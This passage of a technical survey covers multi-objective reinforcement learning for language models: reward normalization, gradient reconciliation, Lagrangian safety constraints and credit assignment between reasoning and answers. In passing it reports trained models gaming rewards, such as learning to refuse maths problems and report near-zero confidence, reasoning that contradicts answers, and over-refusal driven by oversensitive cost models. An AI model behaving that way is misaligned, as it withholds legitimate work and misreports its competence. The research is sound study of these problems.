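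In the four-response example, each response has one positive and one negative advantage, and the highest ratio is only 0.21. Both versions of the filter would drop all four, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. That is safer than the arbitrary update GRPO would make. However, the filter first discards the requests on which helpfulness and safety disagree, and those are the ones a developer most needs the model to learn from.

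### Changing the weights during training

Separate normalization leaves another imbalance, which Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, analysed in October 2026. They call a reward active on a prompt if it differs between the responses, so that its advantages aren't all zero. If reward $k$ is active on a fraction $\pi_k$ of the $B$ prompts in a batch, and each prompt has $G$ responses, its squared advantages add up to

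$$E_k = B\,\pi_k\,(G-1)$$

A reward that is active on a tenth as many prompts therefore contributes a tenth as much. Their method, density-aware reward aggregation (DARA), compensates by multiplying each reward's advantages by

$$w_k = \min\left(w_{\max},\ \sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_k}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fraction for the most active reward and $w_{\max}$ is a cap, which was 5 in the mathematics experiments. The square root appears because $E_k$ is a sum of squares.

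Suppose a model gives four responses per prompt, answers correctly half the time and stays within a length limit 99% of the time. A reward earned with probability $p$ is active with probability $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$, which is 0.875 for correctness and 0.039 for length. DARA would then give the length reward a weight of 4.7.

This made training much faster. DeepSeek-R1-7B reached 99% compliance with a length limit after 50 steps, compared with 142 under GDPO. On tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps instead of 19. But extra weight on one reward reduces performance on others. At step 50, 1.1% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's test responses were overlong, compared with 6.8% under GDPO, but its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 57.5%. A second version of DARA enlarges only the positive advantages, so that it doesn't punish correct but overlong responses more heavily. It did better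 than GDPO on both measures, with 58.3% accuracy and 3.7% overlong responses, though the model's accuracy was 64.7% before training.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) makes the opposite adjustment. It multiplies a reward's weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the fraction of the way the average reward has risen from its minimum to its maximum. If 99% of responses satisfy a length limit and $\gamma = 1$, this method multiplies the limit's weight by 0.01, whereas DARA would multiply it by 4.7. The choice between them should depend on what the other 1% of responses are. A developer can ignore a few overlong proofs, but if 1% of answers are still dangerous, the developer might care about those more than anything else.

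Reweighting doesn't remove the conflict between two rewards. If the answer reward in the four-response example had a weight of 2, the sums would be −1.17, −0.52, 0.13 and 1.56. The answer reward outweighs the other reward, and the response with the worst reasoning again gets the largest boost.

DVAO, one of the methods Zheng and colleagues compare, keeps small differences in reward small. It weights each normalized reward by its standard deviation within the group. With equal base weights, this amounts to subtracting the mean from the summed reward and dividing by the sum of the rewards' standard deviations. In the example, the fourth response gets an advantage of 0.16 and the others get −0.05. On DeepSeek-R1-7B at step 50, DVAO was slightly better than GDPO on accuracy and length. On tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was worse than GDPO on accuracy and format.

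Lu and colleagues instead adjust rewards according to progress on the Pareto front. They measure progress by hypervolume, the volume of the region of outcomes that the best checkpoints so far dominate. If the latest checkpoint enlarges it by $\Delta\text{HV}$, they multiply every reward in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV})$$

which lies between 0.5 and 2. The developer's weights keep their proportions, so this changes the strength of the update and not the balance between objectives. Under standard GRPO it shouldn't even do that, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any factor that all the rewards share. The paper nevertheless reports differences under GRPO, which may be noise unless its implementation omitted the division.

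The factor does matter under REINFORCE, an older algorithm without that normalization, but the results were mixed. With weights that favoured short, clear responses, average accuracy on the Pareto front rose from 0.778 to 0.790 and length fell from 676 tokens to 618. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.788. A second method does change the balance between objectives. It uses gradients to estimate each objective's contribution to overall improvement and adjusts the weights accordingly. On Qwen3-8B, it produced a better Pareto front than three sets of fixed weights.

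### Reconciling the gradients

A developer can also compute a gradient for each reward and combine the gradients instead of the scores. The best-known method is gradient projection. When two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ oppose each other, so that $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, it replaces the first with

$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

which no longer has a component against $g_2$. It does the same for $g_2$ and adds the results. In the earlier example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) become (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.8, 1.4) instead of (0.5, 1). If one objective has priority, the developer can leave its gradient alone and adjust only the other.

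Projection does nothing when the gradients are compatible, but a long gradient can still swamp a short one. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, published a method for this case in September 2026, called objective-wise reconciled policy gradient. Write $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the gradients, $u_1$ and $u_2$ for their directions, $c$ for the cosine of the angle between them and $s$ for their sum. When $c$ is zero or positive, ORPG computes

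$$v = \sqrt{n_1}\,u_1 + \sqrt{n_2}\,u_2, \qquad z = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha \lVert s \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.25\,c$$

and rescales $z$ to the length of $s$. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, their contributions are 9 to 1 in the plain sum and 3 to 1 in $v$. With a cosine of 0.6, the final ratio is about 7 to 1, so each step is only a mild correction. When the gradients oppose each other, ORPG uses projection.

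The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca prompts, with three runs per method. The scores are averages over three test sets. The last four methods compute a separate gradient for each reward.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD2PO, strict | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
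| Projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG (both) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

ORPG is clearly ahead on both objectives, and nearly all of its advantage over the plain sum comes from rebalancing compatible gradients. Some of its lead over GDPO has another source, since the plain sum of gradients already beat GDPO on harmlessness. Adding gradients is equivalent to adding advantages except where updates are clipped, so that part of the gain must come from how Fang and colleagues scaled the advantages and clipped the updates. Across the three independent training runs, ORPG's helpfulness score had a surprisingly small standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.073 for the plain sum.

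The results on mathematics depend even more on how the researchers defined the advantages. They compared response lengths only among correct responses, much like the conditional length reward above. ORPG reached 66.7% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 65.5% for the original model, but the plain sum of gradients with the same advantages reached 66.0%. ORPG's responses averaged 2,554 tokens and GRPO's averaged 1,568. When the researchers cut every response off at 2,048 tokens, GRPO reached 51.1% accuracy and ORPG 47.0%.

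Gradient methods also work without a reward model. Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, trains on pairs of responses with a separate preference label for each objective. It uses direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. RACO starts from the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients and adds a correction that favours whichever objective would improve least. Earlier versions of this correction could overshoot and favour an objective the user had given little weight, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight. In the summary data, the better summary was the longer one in 60% of pairs, so quality often conflicted with conciseness. With unequal weights, RACO improved both on Qwen3-4B, while the two rival methods generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense. On safety, a GPT-5.1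 judge preferred RACO's responses more than half the time in 18 of 24 comparisons, and win rates across all 24 ranged from 43% to 79%.

### What compatible gradients imply about conflict

Fang and colleagues also recorded how often the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients opposed each other. Under the plain sum, they never did in 100 steps. The average cosine between them was 0.69 in the first third of training, 0.62 in the second and 0.52 in the last. Projection alone was never triggered, so the small difference between those two rows of the table is noise. Under ORPG, conflicts first appeared in the last third of training, in 19% of updates. By then the model was scoring much better on both objectives than under the plain sum. This makes sense if a model can improve on both objectives for a long time before it gets close to the Pareto front.

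So opposed gradients can't explain why the plain sum did worse here, just as they couldn't explain the fall in accuracy that Lu and Jiang studied. In the helpfulness and harmlessness runs, the more likely problem is imbalance, with one gradient too large for the other to have much effect. The experiment doesn't show whether fixing this requires a new algorithm, because Fang and colleagues gave both rewards a weight of 1, and better fixed weights might have achieved some of the same gain.

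The *GD2PO* paper, however, reports persistent conflict throughout helpfulness and safety training, also on Alpaca prompts. The two findings are compatible because *GD2PO* counts individual responses whose two advantages have opposite signs, while Fang and colleagues compare gradients averaged over many responses. If the two advantages follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, a third of responses have opposite signs even though the objectives agree overall.

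The averages may also hide conflicts on the prompts that matter most. Alpaca consists largely of ordinary instructions, for which a more helpful answer is usually no less safe. On dialogue data with more dangerous requests, Lee and colleagues' two reward models mostly disagreed. A batch with a few borderline requests among many ordinary ones could have compatible gradients overall even if the gradients conflict on the borderline requests.

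None of these methods can resolve a conflict between the parts of a single response. ORPG keeps the rewards separate the longest, but its update is a weighted sum of two gradients, each covering every token. Apart from clipping, this is the same as giving each response a single advantage with adjusted weights. In the four-response example, ORPG could favour the fourth response for its answer or penalize it for its reasoning, but not both.

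## Maximizing one reward under a limit on another

To use a weighted sum, a developer has to decide how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth. It is often easier to decide how much harm is tolerable, for instance that at most 1% of responses may break a rule. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from such a limit:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d$$

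Here $J_R$ is the model's average reward, $J_C$ is its average cost, such as a harmfulness score, and $d$ is the limit.

### Finding the weight by training

The standard method combines the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training adjusts the model to raise this expression and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to lower it, in alternating updates. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the model's update is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The program then measures the average cost of recent responses and changes the multiplier:

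$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. If the cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the next model update penalizes cost more heavily. If the cost is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the reward counts for more.

At any moment, the model is still training on a weighted sum, but the developer sets the limit and training finds the weight. Setting a limit can also settle a choice that a weighted sum leaves open. In the earlier example, refusing scored 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, complying scored 1.0 and 0.2, and at the weight where the two tied, every mixture of them was equally good. If the developer requires an average safety of at least 0.6, the best policy refuses exactly half the time. The two responses tie when the multiplier is 1.125, which is the same trade-off as the weight of 0.47 on helpfulness.

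### Why the updates can go in circles

In that example, let $p$ be the probability of refusing. The Lagrangian works out to

$$0.55 + 0.8\,(p - 0.5)(\lambda - 1.125)$$

Apart from the constants, this is the function $f(x, y) = xy$, where $x$ is the multiplier's distance from 1.125 and $y$ is the refusal rate's distance from one half. The multiplier's updates lower $f$ and the model's updates raise it. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

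$$x' = x - \eta y, \quad y' = y + \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step therefore moves the pair further from the solution at (0, 0). With $\eta = 0.1$, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps, and its distance from the solution grows by 64% in 100 steps. When the model refuses too often, the multiplier falls until the refusal rate returns to one half. By then the multiplier is at its lowest, so the model then complies too often.

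If the model and the multiplier update in turn, so that the model's step uses the multiplier's new value, they stay on a bounded loop instead of spiralling outwards, but they still never settle.

The average over the loop does settle, because each step changes $x$ by $-\eta y$. The average of $y$ over $T$ steps is therefore $(x_0 - x_T)/(\eta T)$, which shrinks towards zero as long as $x$ stays bounded. The average refusal rate approaches one half even if individual checkpoints refuse far too much or too little. To benefit from this directly, a developer would have to keep many checkpoints and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters, as Kim and Kumar do in their over-refusal experiment, is more practical, but the resulting model may not match the checkpoints' average behavior.

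Damping makes the final model itself converge. Suppose we add a penalty of $\mu y^2/2$ for moving the model away from $y = 0$, so its update becomes $y' = y + \eta(x - \mu y)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the distance to the equilibrium now shrinks by about 0.5% per step on average. A KL penalty has a similar effect because it makes the model's behavior change gradually with the multiplier instead of jumping between extremes.

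Another remedy is an optimistic update, which uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one to anticipate the other side's next update. In this example, it also shrinks the distance by about 0.5% per step. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It notes that ordinary alternating updates generally need extra assumptions or special designs to converge for models with adjustable parameters.

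### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators ranked responses separately on the two criteria and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A positive cost means a response is probably unsafe, and a negative cost means it is probably safe. Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged the criteria separately (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

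The researchers first tried to limit the cost of every possible response, but found this too hard to enforce and limited the average cost instead. They updated the multiplier $\lambda$ using a moving average of recent costs, and divided the model's update by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier didn't cause large updates.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. The share of its responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful than the original. These gains don't all come from the Lagrange multiplier, because each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts researchers had written to provoke unsafe answers.

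In a more informative comparison, the team trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged the responses from Safe RLHF to be better. In theory, some fixed weight should lead to the same final trade-off as the multiplier. Safe RLHF may have done better because changing the weight during training helps, or because the best fixed weight lay between the ones tested.

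### Later versions

A limit on average cost allows very safe responses to offset dangerous ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. The average is then 2.5, and it can reach zero only if every response is safe. Safe responses are trained on helpfulness alone, and the penalty on unsafe ones can only rise or stay the same during training, up to a cap.

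| Starting model | Method | Safe responses (cost model) | Safe responses (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

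RePO was safer by both measures. The GPT-4 figures are better evidence, because RePO trained on the cost model used for the other column. They suggest that the models fell well short of responding safely every time.

Another weakness is that a model can meet the limit on its training prompts but exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make the limit stricter during training by adding a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. They then test the trained model on held-out prompts. If a statistical upper bound on its average cost is above the limit, the method returns no model.

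With an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method had no failures in 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable support for the guarantee. In a separate test of five limits, with one run each, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee covers only the cost model's average score on similar prompts, so it doesn't rule out safety compensation or errors in the cost model.

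Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, get rid of the multiplier's updates. They object that the usual guarantees hold only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. Their method maximizes

$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C - d,\, 0)$$

with a large, fixed $\lambda$. The argument for it is short. The best model under this formula must score at least as well as the best model that obeys the limit, which pays no penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, breaking the limit can gain at most $R_{\max}$, so the excess cost can't be more than $R_{\max}/\lambda$. The paper states this bound for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, but in that case the possible gain, and therefore the bound, is twice as large.

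The researchers chose $\lambda$ by trying several values, which brings back some of the manual tuning that constraints were supposed to avoid. The penalty also applies to the average cost, so safety compensation is still possible.

Human evaluators preferred the new model to Safe RLHF on harmlessness in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and preferred Safe RLHF in 455. On helpfulness, the figures were 602 and 503. But the researchers had also replaced the cost model, so it isn't clear how much the fixed penalty contributed. The cost model may have mattered a lot, since Safe RLHF's version gave a high harm score to a response that only told a novelist to call a locksmith. With a cost model like that, training under a stricter limit mostly makes a model avoid alarming words.

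### Multipliers in GRPO

Safe RLHF used PPO. In GRPO, the multiplier has a side effect, which Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed in February 2026. If a program combines the reward and costs into a score $S$ and then normalizes it, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\, Z_R \;-\; \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\, Z_k$$

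where $Z_R$ and $Z_k$ are the separately normalized reward and costs, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group of responses. The effective weight of a cost is therefore not $\lambda_k$ but $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them changes every weight.

Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, two costs each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and all three are uncorrelated. The reward has a weight of 1, and the first cost's multiplier rises from 0.2 to 1 while the second's stays at 0.2.

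| Term | Effective weight before | Effective weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| First cost | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Second cost | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The first multiplier rose fivefold, but its effective weight only slightly more than doubled, and the weights on the reward and the second cost fell by more than half. On a single prompt, those two weights keep the same ratio. But the standard deviations differ between prompts, so the balance can still shift over a whole batch.

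The fix is to normalize the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, in the same order as GDPO. The weights in the example would then go from 1, 0.2 and 0.2 to 1, 1 and 0.2. Girgis and colleagues also make the weights add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the others, but by a predictable amount.

However, this changes how heavily each violation is penalized. If four of eight responses break a rule, each violation has a normalized cost of 1. If only one does, its normalized cost is 2.65. The limit still applies to the actual violation rate, because the multiplier's update uses that rate. If all eight responses break the rule, the normalized costs are all zero, and the model learns nothing about the rule from that prompt, however large the multiplier is.

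The researchers first tested the correction in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while entering lava and running low on battery no more than 1% of the time. When the scores were combined before normalization, violations quickly fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. This agent was safer than it needed to be, and the developer had no reliable way to make it less cautious. With separate normalization, the agent used the 1% it was allowed, and results varied less over five runs.

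They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. It had to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction 99% of the time. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, combined first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, normalized separately | 0.623 | 0.385 |
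| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

On real scenes, using constraints produced most of the improvement, and the correction added a little. The correction mattered more on synthetic scenes, though PPO with multipliers did slightly better there. When the program combined the scores first, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area took almost all the weight, but the model still didn't reach its target. Even the corrected version stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8% of real test scenes.

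The third experiment used school mathematics problems. The model was rewarded for short answers, with limits on how often they could be wrong or badly formatted. The table shows accuracy and average length in tokens for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
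| Constrained GRPO, normalized separately | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |

The gain is clearest on the smallest model, where the corrected method was more accurate than GDPO at about the same length. On the largest model, it was 12 points more accurate but used twice as many tokens. A GDPO user could have moved towards that trade-off by giving length a smaller weight. The advantage of the constraint is that the developer doesn't have to find that weight by trial and error.

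### How much the adaptive multiplier adds

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of adaptive multipliers from that of normalization. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Under ordinary GRPO, its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. The researchers therefore set minimum scores for consistency and for describing the image accurately. They counted consistency only when the answer was correct, so that the model could not meet the requirement with coherent wrong answers.

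| Method | Accuracy | Inconsistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| GRPO, quality rewards added before normalizing | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Separate normalization, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate normalization, adaptive multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Separate normalization with fixed multipliers produced the whole gain in consistency. Adaptive multipliers added 0.8 points of accuracy but made the reasoning slightly less consistent. This would be expected if consistency was already above the 95% minimum, since its multiplier would fall and accuracy would count for more. But the difference is small enough to be noise. Adaptive multipliers would probably have helped more if the fixed weights had been badly chosen, as some were in the Safe RLHF comparison.

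### Limits on responses and limits on steps

All these methods measure cost over a whole response. Suppose a model gives three responses of two steps each, and the limit is 0.3.

| Response | Cost of first step | Cost of second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average over all three responses is 0.3, so the model satisfies the kind of limit Safe RLHF uses. A limit on each response's average, which is closer to the limit RePO uses, rules out C. A limit on every step also rules out B, because a harmless first step can't make up for a harmful second one. Limiting every step matters most for agents, whose actions can do damage that later good behavior doesn't undo.

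Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, published a theory of such limits in October 2026. They measure violation over $K$ attempts at a task of $H$ steps as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(c_{h}^{k} - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

where $c_h^k$ is the expected cost of the action at step $h$ of attempt $k$ and $\tau$ is the limit. An action counts as safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every situation it could lead to still offers a safe action. Opening a customer's file may be harmless in itself, for example, but it is unsafe if every possible next action would expose private data. An algorithm can find the safe actions by working backwards from the last step.

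Ruling out unsafe actions can also make learning easier, because it removes some of the random outcomes that make rewards noisy. The paper's algorithm learns which actions are safe by trying them. Its total violation of the limit over $K$ attempts grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average violation per attempt shrinks towards zero.

These results don't transfer directly to language models. The bound grows with the number of possible states, and twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{94}$ different texts. A step-wise limit also needs a cost for every step, and a cost model that scores whole responses doesn't provide one.

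### Constraints change the weights, not the credit

A multiplier sets how heavily a cost is weighted, but it doesn't assign that cost to particular tokens. In Constrained GRPO and Faithful GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage. Girgis and colleagues note that their analysis extends to limits on individual actions, but they tested only limits on whole attempts.

In the earlier example of four responses, the first had the best reasoning and the worst answer, and the fourth had the reverse. Suppose the developer sets a minimum for the reasoning reward. If the multiplier on that reward rises to 2, the advantages after separate normalization are 1.42, 0.42, −0.61 and −1.23, and the update favours every token of the first response, including the worst answer. If the multiplier falls to 0.5, the update favours the worst reasoning, just as it did when the answer reward had a weight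 of 2. No value of the multiplier makes the update favour both the best reasoning and the best answer.

PPO partly avoids this. Safe RLHF and RePO also give the cost only at the last token, but they train networks to predict the final reward and cost from the text so far. A token that raises the predicted cost can then receive a larger share of the penalty. These differences between tokens come from the prediction networks, not the constraint, and are only as accurate as the networks' predictions.

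During training, Faithful GRPO uses a judge model to check each sentence of the reasoning against the image, then averages the results into one score for the response, which discards information that could have helped. If one response has nine accurate sentences and one false one, and the others in its group have no false sentences, the grounding term makes all ten sentences less likely, even though the judge identified the false one.

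## Giving each part of a response its own reward

A weight or a constraint sets how much each reward counts. A developer who scores the reasoning and the answer separately also has to decide which tokens each score applies to. This choice affects how noisy the updates are, and one popular option also changes the goal of training.

### Three ways to assign credit

Suppose a model writes some reasoning $z$ and then an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward $r_1(z)$ depends only on the reasoning, while $r_2(z, y)$ can depend on both. The developer wants to maximize the average total:

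$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1(z) + r_2(z, y)\big]$$

The probability of the whole response is $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$. Its logarithm is a sum, so the policy gradient has one part for each segment:

$$s_z = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x), \qquad s_y = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Moving the parameters along $s_z$ makes the reasoning more likely, and moving them along $s_y$ makes the answer more likely given that reasoning. An update multiplies each direction by a score and adds the results. There are three obvious choices of score.

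| Scheme | Score for reasoning tokens | Score for answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full sum | $r_1 + r_2$ | $r_1 + r_2$ |
| Reward-to-go | $r_1 + r_2$ | $r_2$ |
| Own reward | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |

A summed outcome reward credits every token with the full sum of the rewards. Reward-to-go is the usual name for crediting a token only with the rewards that come after it, as the step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does. Own-reward credit gives each segment only its own score, and Kim and Kumar use it to reduce over-refusal.

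### Why the reasoning's score only adds noise to the answer

The full sum and reward-to-go differ by the term $r_1 s_y$. Once the model has written its reasoning, $r_1(z)$ is a fixed number. Averaging over the answers the model might then write gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r_1 s_y \mid z] = r_1(z) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) = r_1(z)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) = 0$$

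The last sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Intuitively, the term pushes every possible answer up by the same amount, but they can't all become more likely. So the two schemes have the same expected gradient. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its Spinning Up course, proves this for any reward that arrives before an action.

The proof doesn't work in the other direction. Given the model's own probabilities, the reasoning's score gives no further information about which answer the model will draw, but a good answer is some evidence about the reasoning that led to it. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) proved more generally that crediting each random choice with only the costs it influences is enough to get the right gradient, and that the baseline for that choice can use anything the choice does not influence.

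A term that averages to zero can still distort an update computed from a small sample. Suppose the reasoning and the answer each score 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. A single parameter controls the odds of a good answer, and $s_y$ is 0.5 for a good answer and −0.5 for a bad one. The table shows the update to that parameter after subtracting the average score.

| Reasoning score | Answer score | Update under the full sum | Update under reward-to-go |
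|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both columns average 0.25, but under the full sum, half the responses give the model no training signal for answering, because a good score on one segment cancels a bad score on the other.

A better baseline also removes this noise. If the baseline for the answer tokens is $r_1(z) + V_2(z)$, where $V_2(z)$ is the average answer reward after reasoning $z$, then $r_1$ cancels and the advantage is $r_2 - V_2(z)$. GRPO instead subtracts the group's average, which is the same for every response, so the differences in $r_1$ remain in the advantage.

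Leaving out $r_1$ doesn't always make the updates less noisy. Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021), in *Factored Policy Gradients*, studied the general case of crediting each objective only to the actions that influence it. They found that the change in variance has two parts, one that always favours leaving out the irrelevant rewards and one that can favour either choice. For example, $r_1$ could help if higher-scoring reasoning tends to lead to lower-scoring answers, so that $V_2(z) = 0.9 - r_1(z)$. The average total is then 0.9, and subtracting it from $r_1 + r_2$ leaves exactly $r_2 - V_2(z)$, so including $r_1$ gives the answer a perfect baseline. This is more likely when objectives conflict, which is also when a developer would want to separate them.

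In GRPO, subtracting the group mean keeps the two expected gradients equal, but dividing by the standard deviation of the summed rewards does not, because the standard deviation depends on the answers as well as the reasoning. Clipping can also make them unequal.

### What own-reward credit leaves out

Own-reward credit and reward-to-go treat the answer tokens identically. On the reasoning tokens they differ by

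$$\mathbb{E}[r_2 s_z] = \mathbb{E}[V_2(z)\, s_z]$$

This term trains the model to write reasoning that leads to good answers. It is zero if the average answer reward is the same after any reasoning. Otherwise it is generally nonzero, so own-reward credit has a different expected gradient from the other two schemes.

For example, suppose a model can reason briefly or thoroughly. Brief reasoning earns a reasoning reward of 0.2 and leads to answers that score 0.3 on average. Thorough reasoning earns no reasoning reward but leads to answers that score 0.9 on average. Thorough reasoning has the higher total, 0.9 compared with 0.5, so the full sum and reward-to-go both favour it. Own-reward credit favours brief reasoning, however much data is used, because the reasoning tokens get no credit for the better answers.

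Sometimes a developer wants to drop the term. Pavlenko and colleagues train a model to solve a mathematics problem and then report its confidence $q$ that the solution is correct. Suppose the solution earns 1 if it is correct, and the confidence report earns $\log q$ after a correct solution and $\log(1-q)$ after a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$ and honestly reports $q = p$, the average total is

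$$p + p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression is $1 + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.27. When the model solves a problem less often than that, small improvements in accuracy lower the total reward, because guaranteed failure is easier to predict than occasional success. With GRPO on the summed reward, the researchers often saw the model learn to refuse the problem and report almost no confidence. Own-reward credit removes this incentive by leaving the confidence score out of the reward for the solution tokens.

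Kim and Kumar have a similar reason for dropping this term. They reward a model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and for giving a safe answer. Their starting model writes safer answers after safer reasoning, so applying the answer's reward to the reasoning would discourage the exploration that the other reward is meant to encourage. If the model learns to answer safely after any reasoning, $V_2(z)$ becomes constant and the dropped term disappears. The bias then affects the course of training but not its end point.

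### A game between segments

If separate parameters controlled the two segments, own-reward credit would be easy to analyse. The reasoning would improve on $r_1$ regardless of the answers, and the answers would adapt to the reasoning. Training would tend towards the reasoning that $r_1$ favours most, followed by the best answer given that reasoning. The two segments could not cycle, because the reasoning would never react to the answers.

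In a language model the same parameters control both players, so training may not be improving any single quantity. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, studied policy-gradient updates that discount later rewards in the usual way. With a discount factor of zero, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. If we treat each segment as one action, this is own-reward credit.

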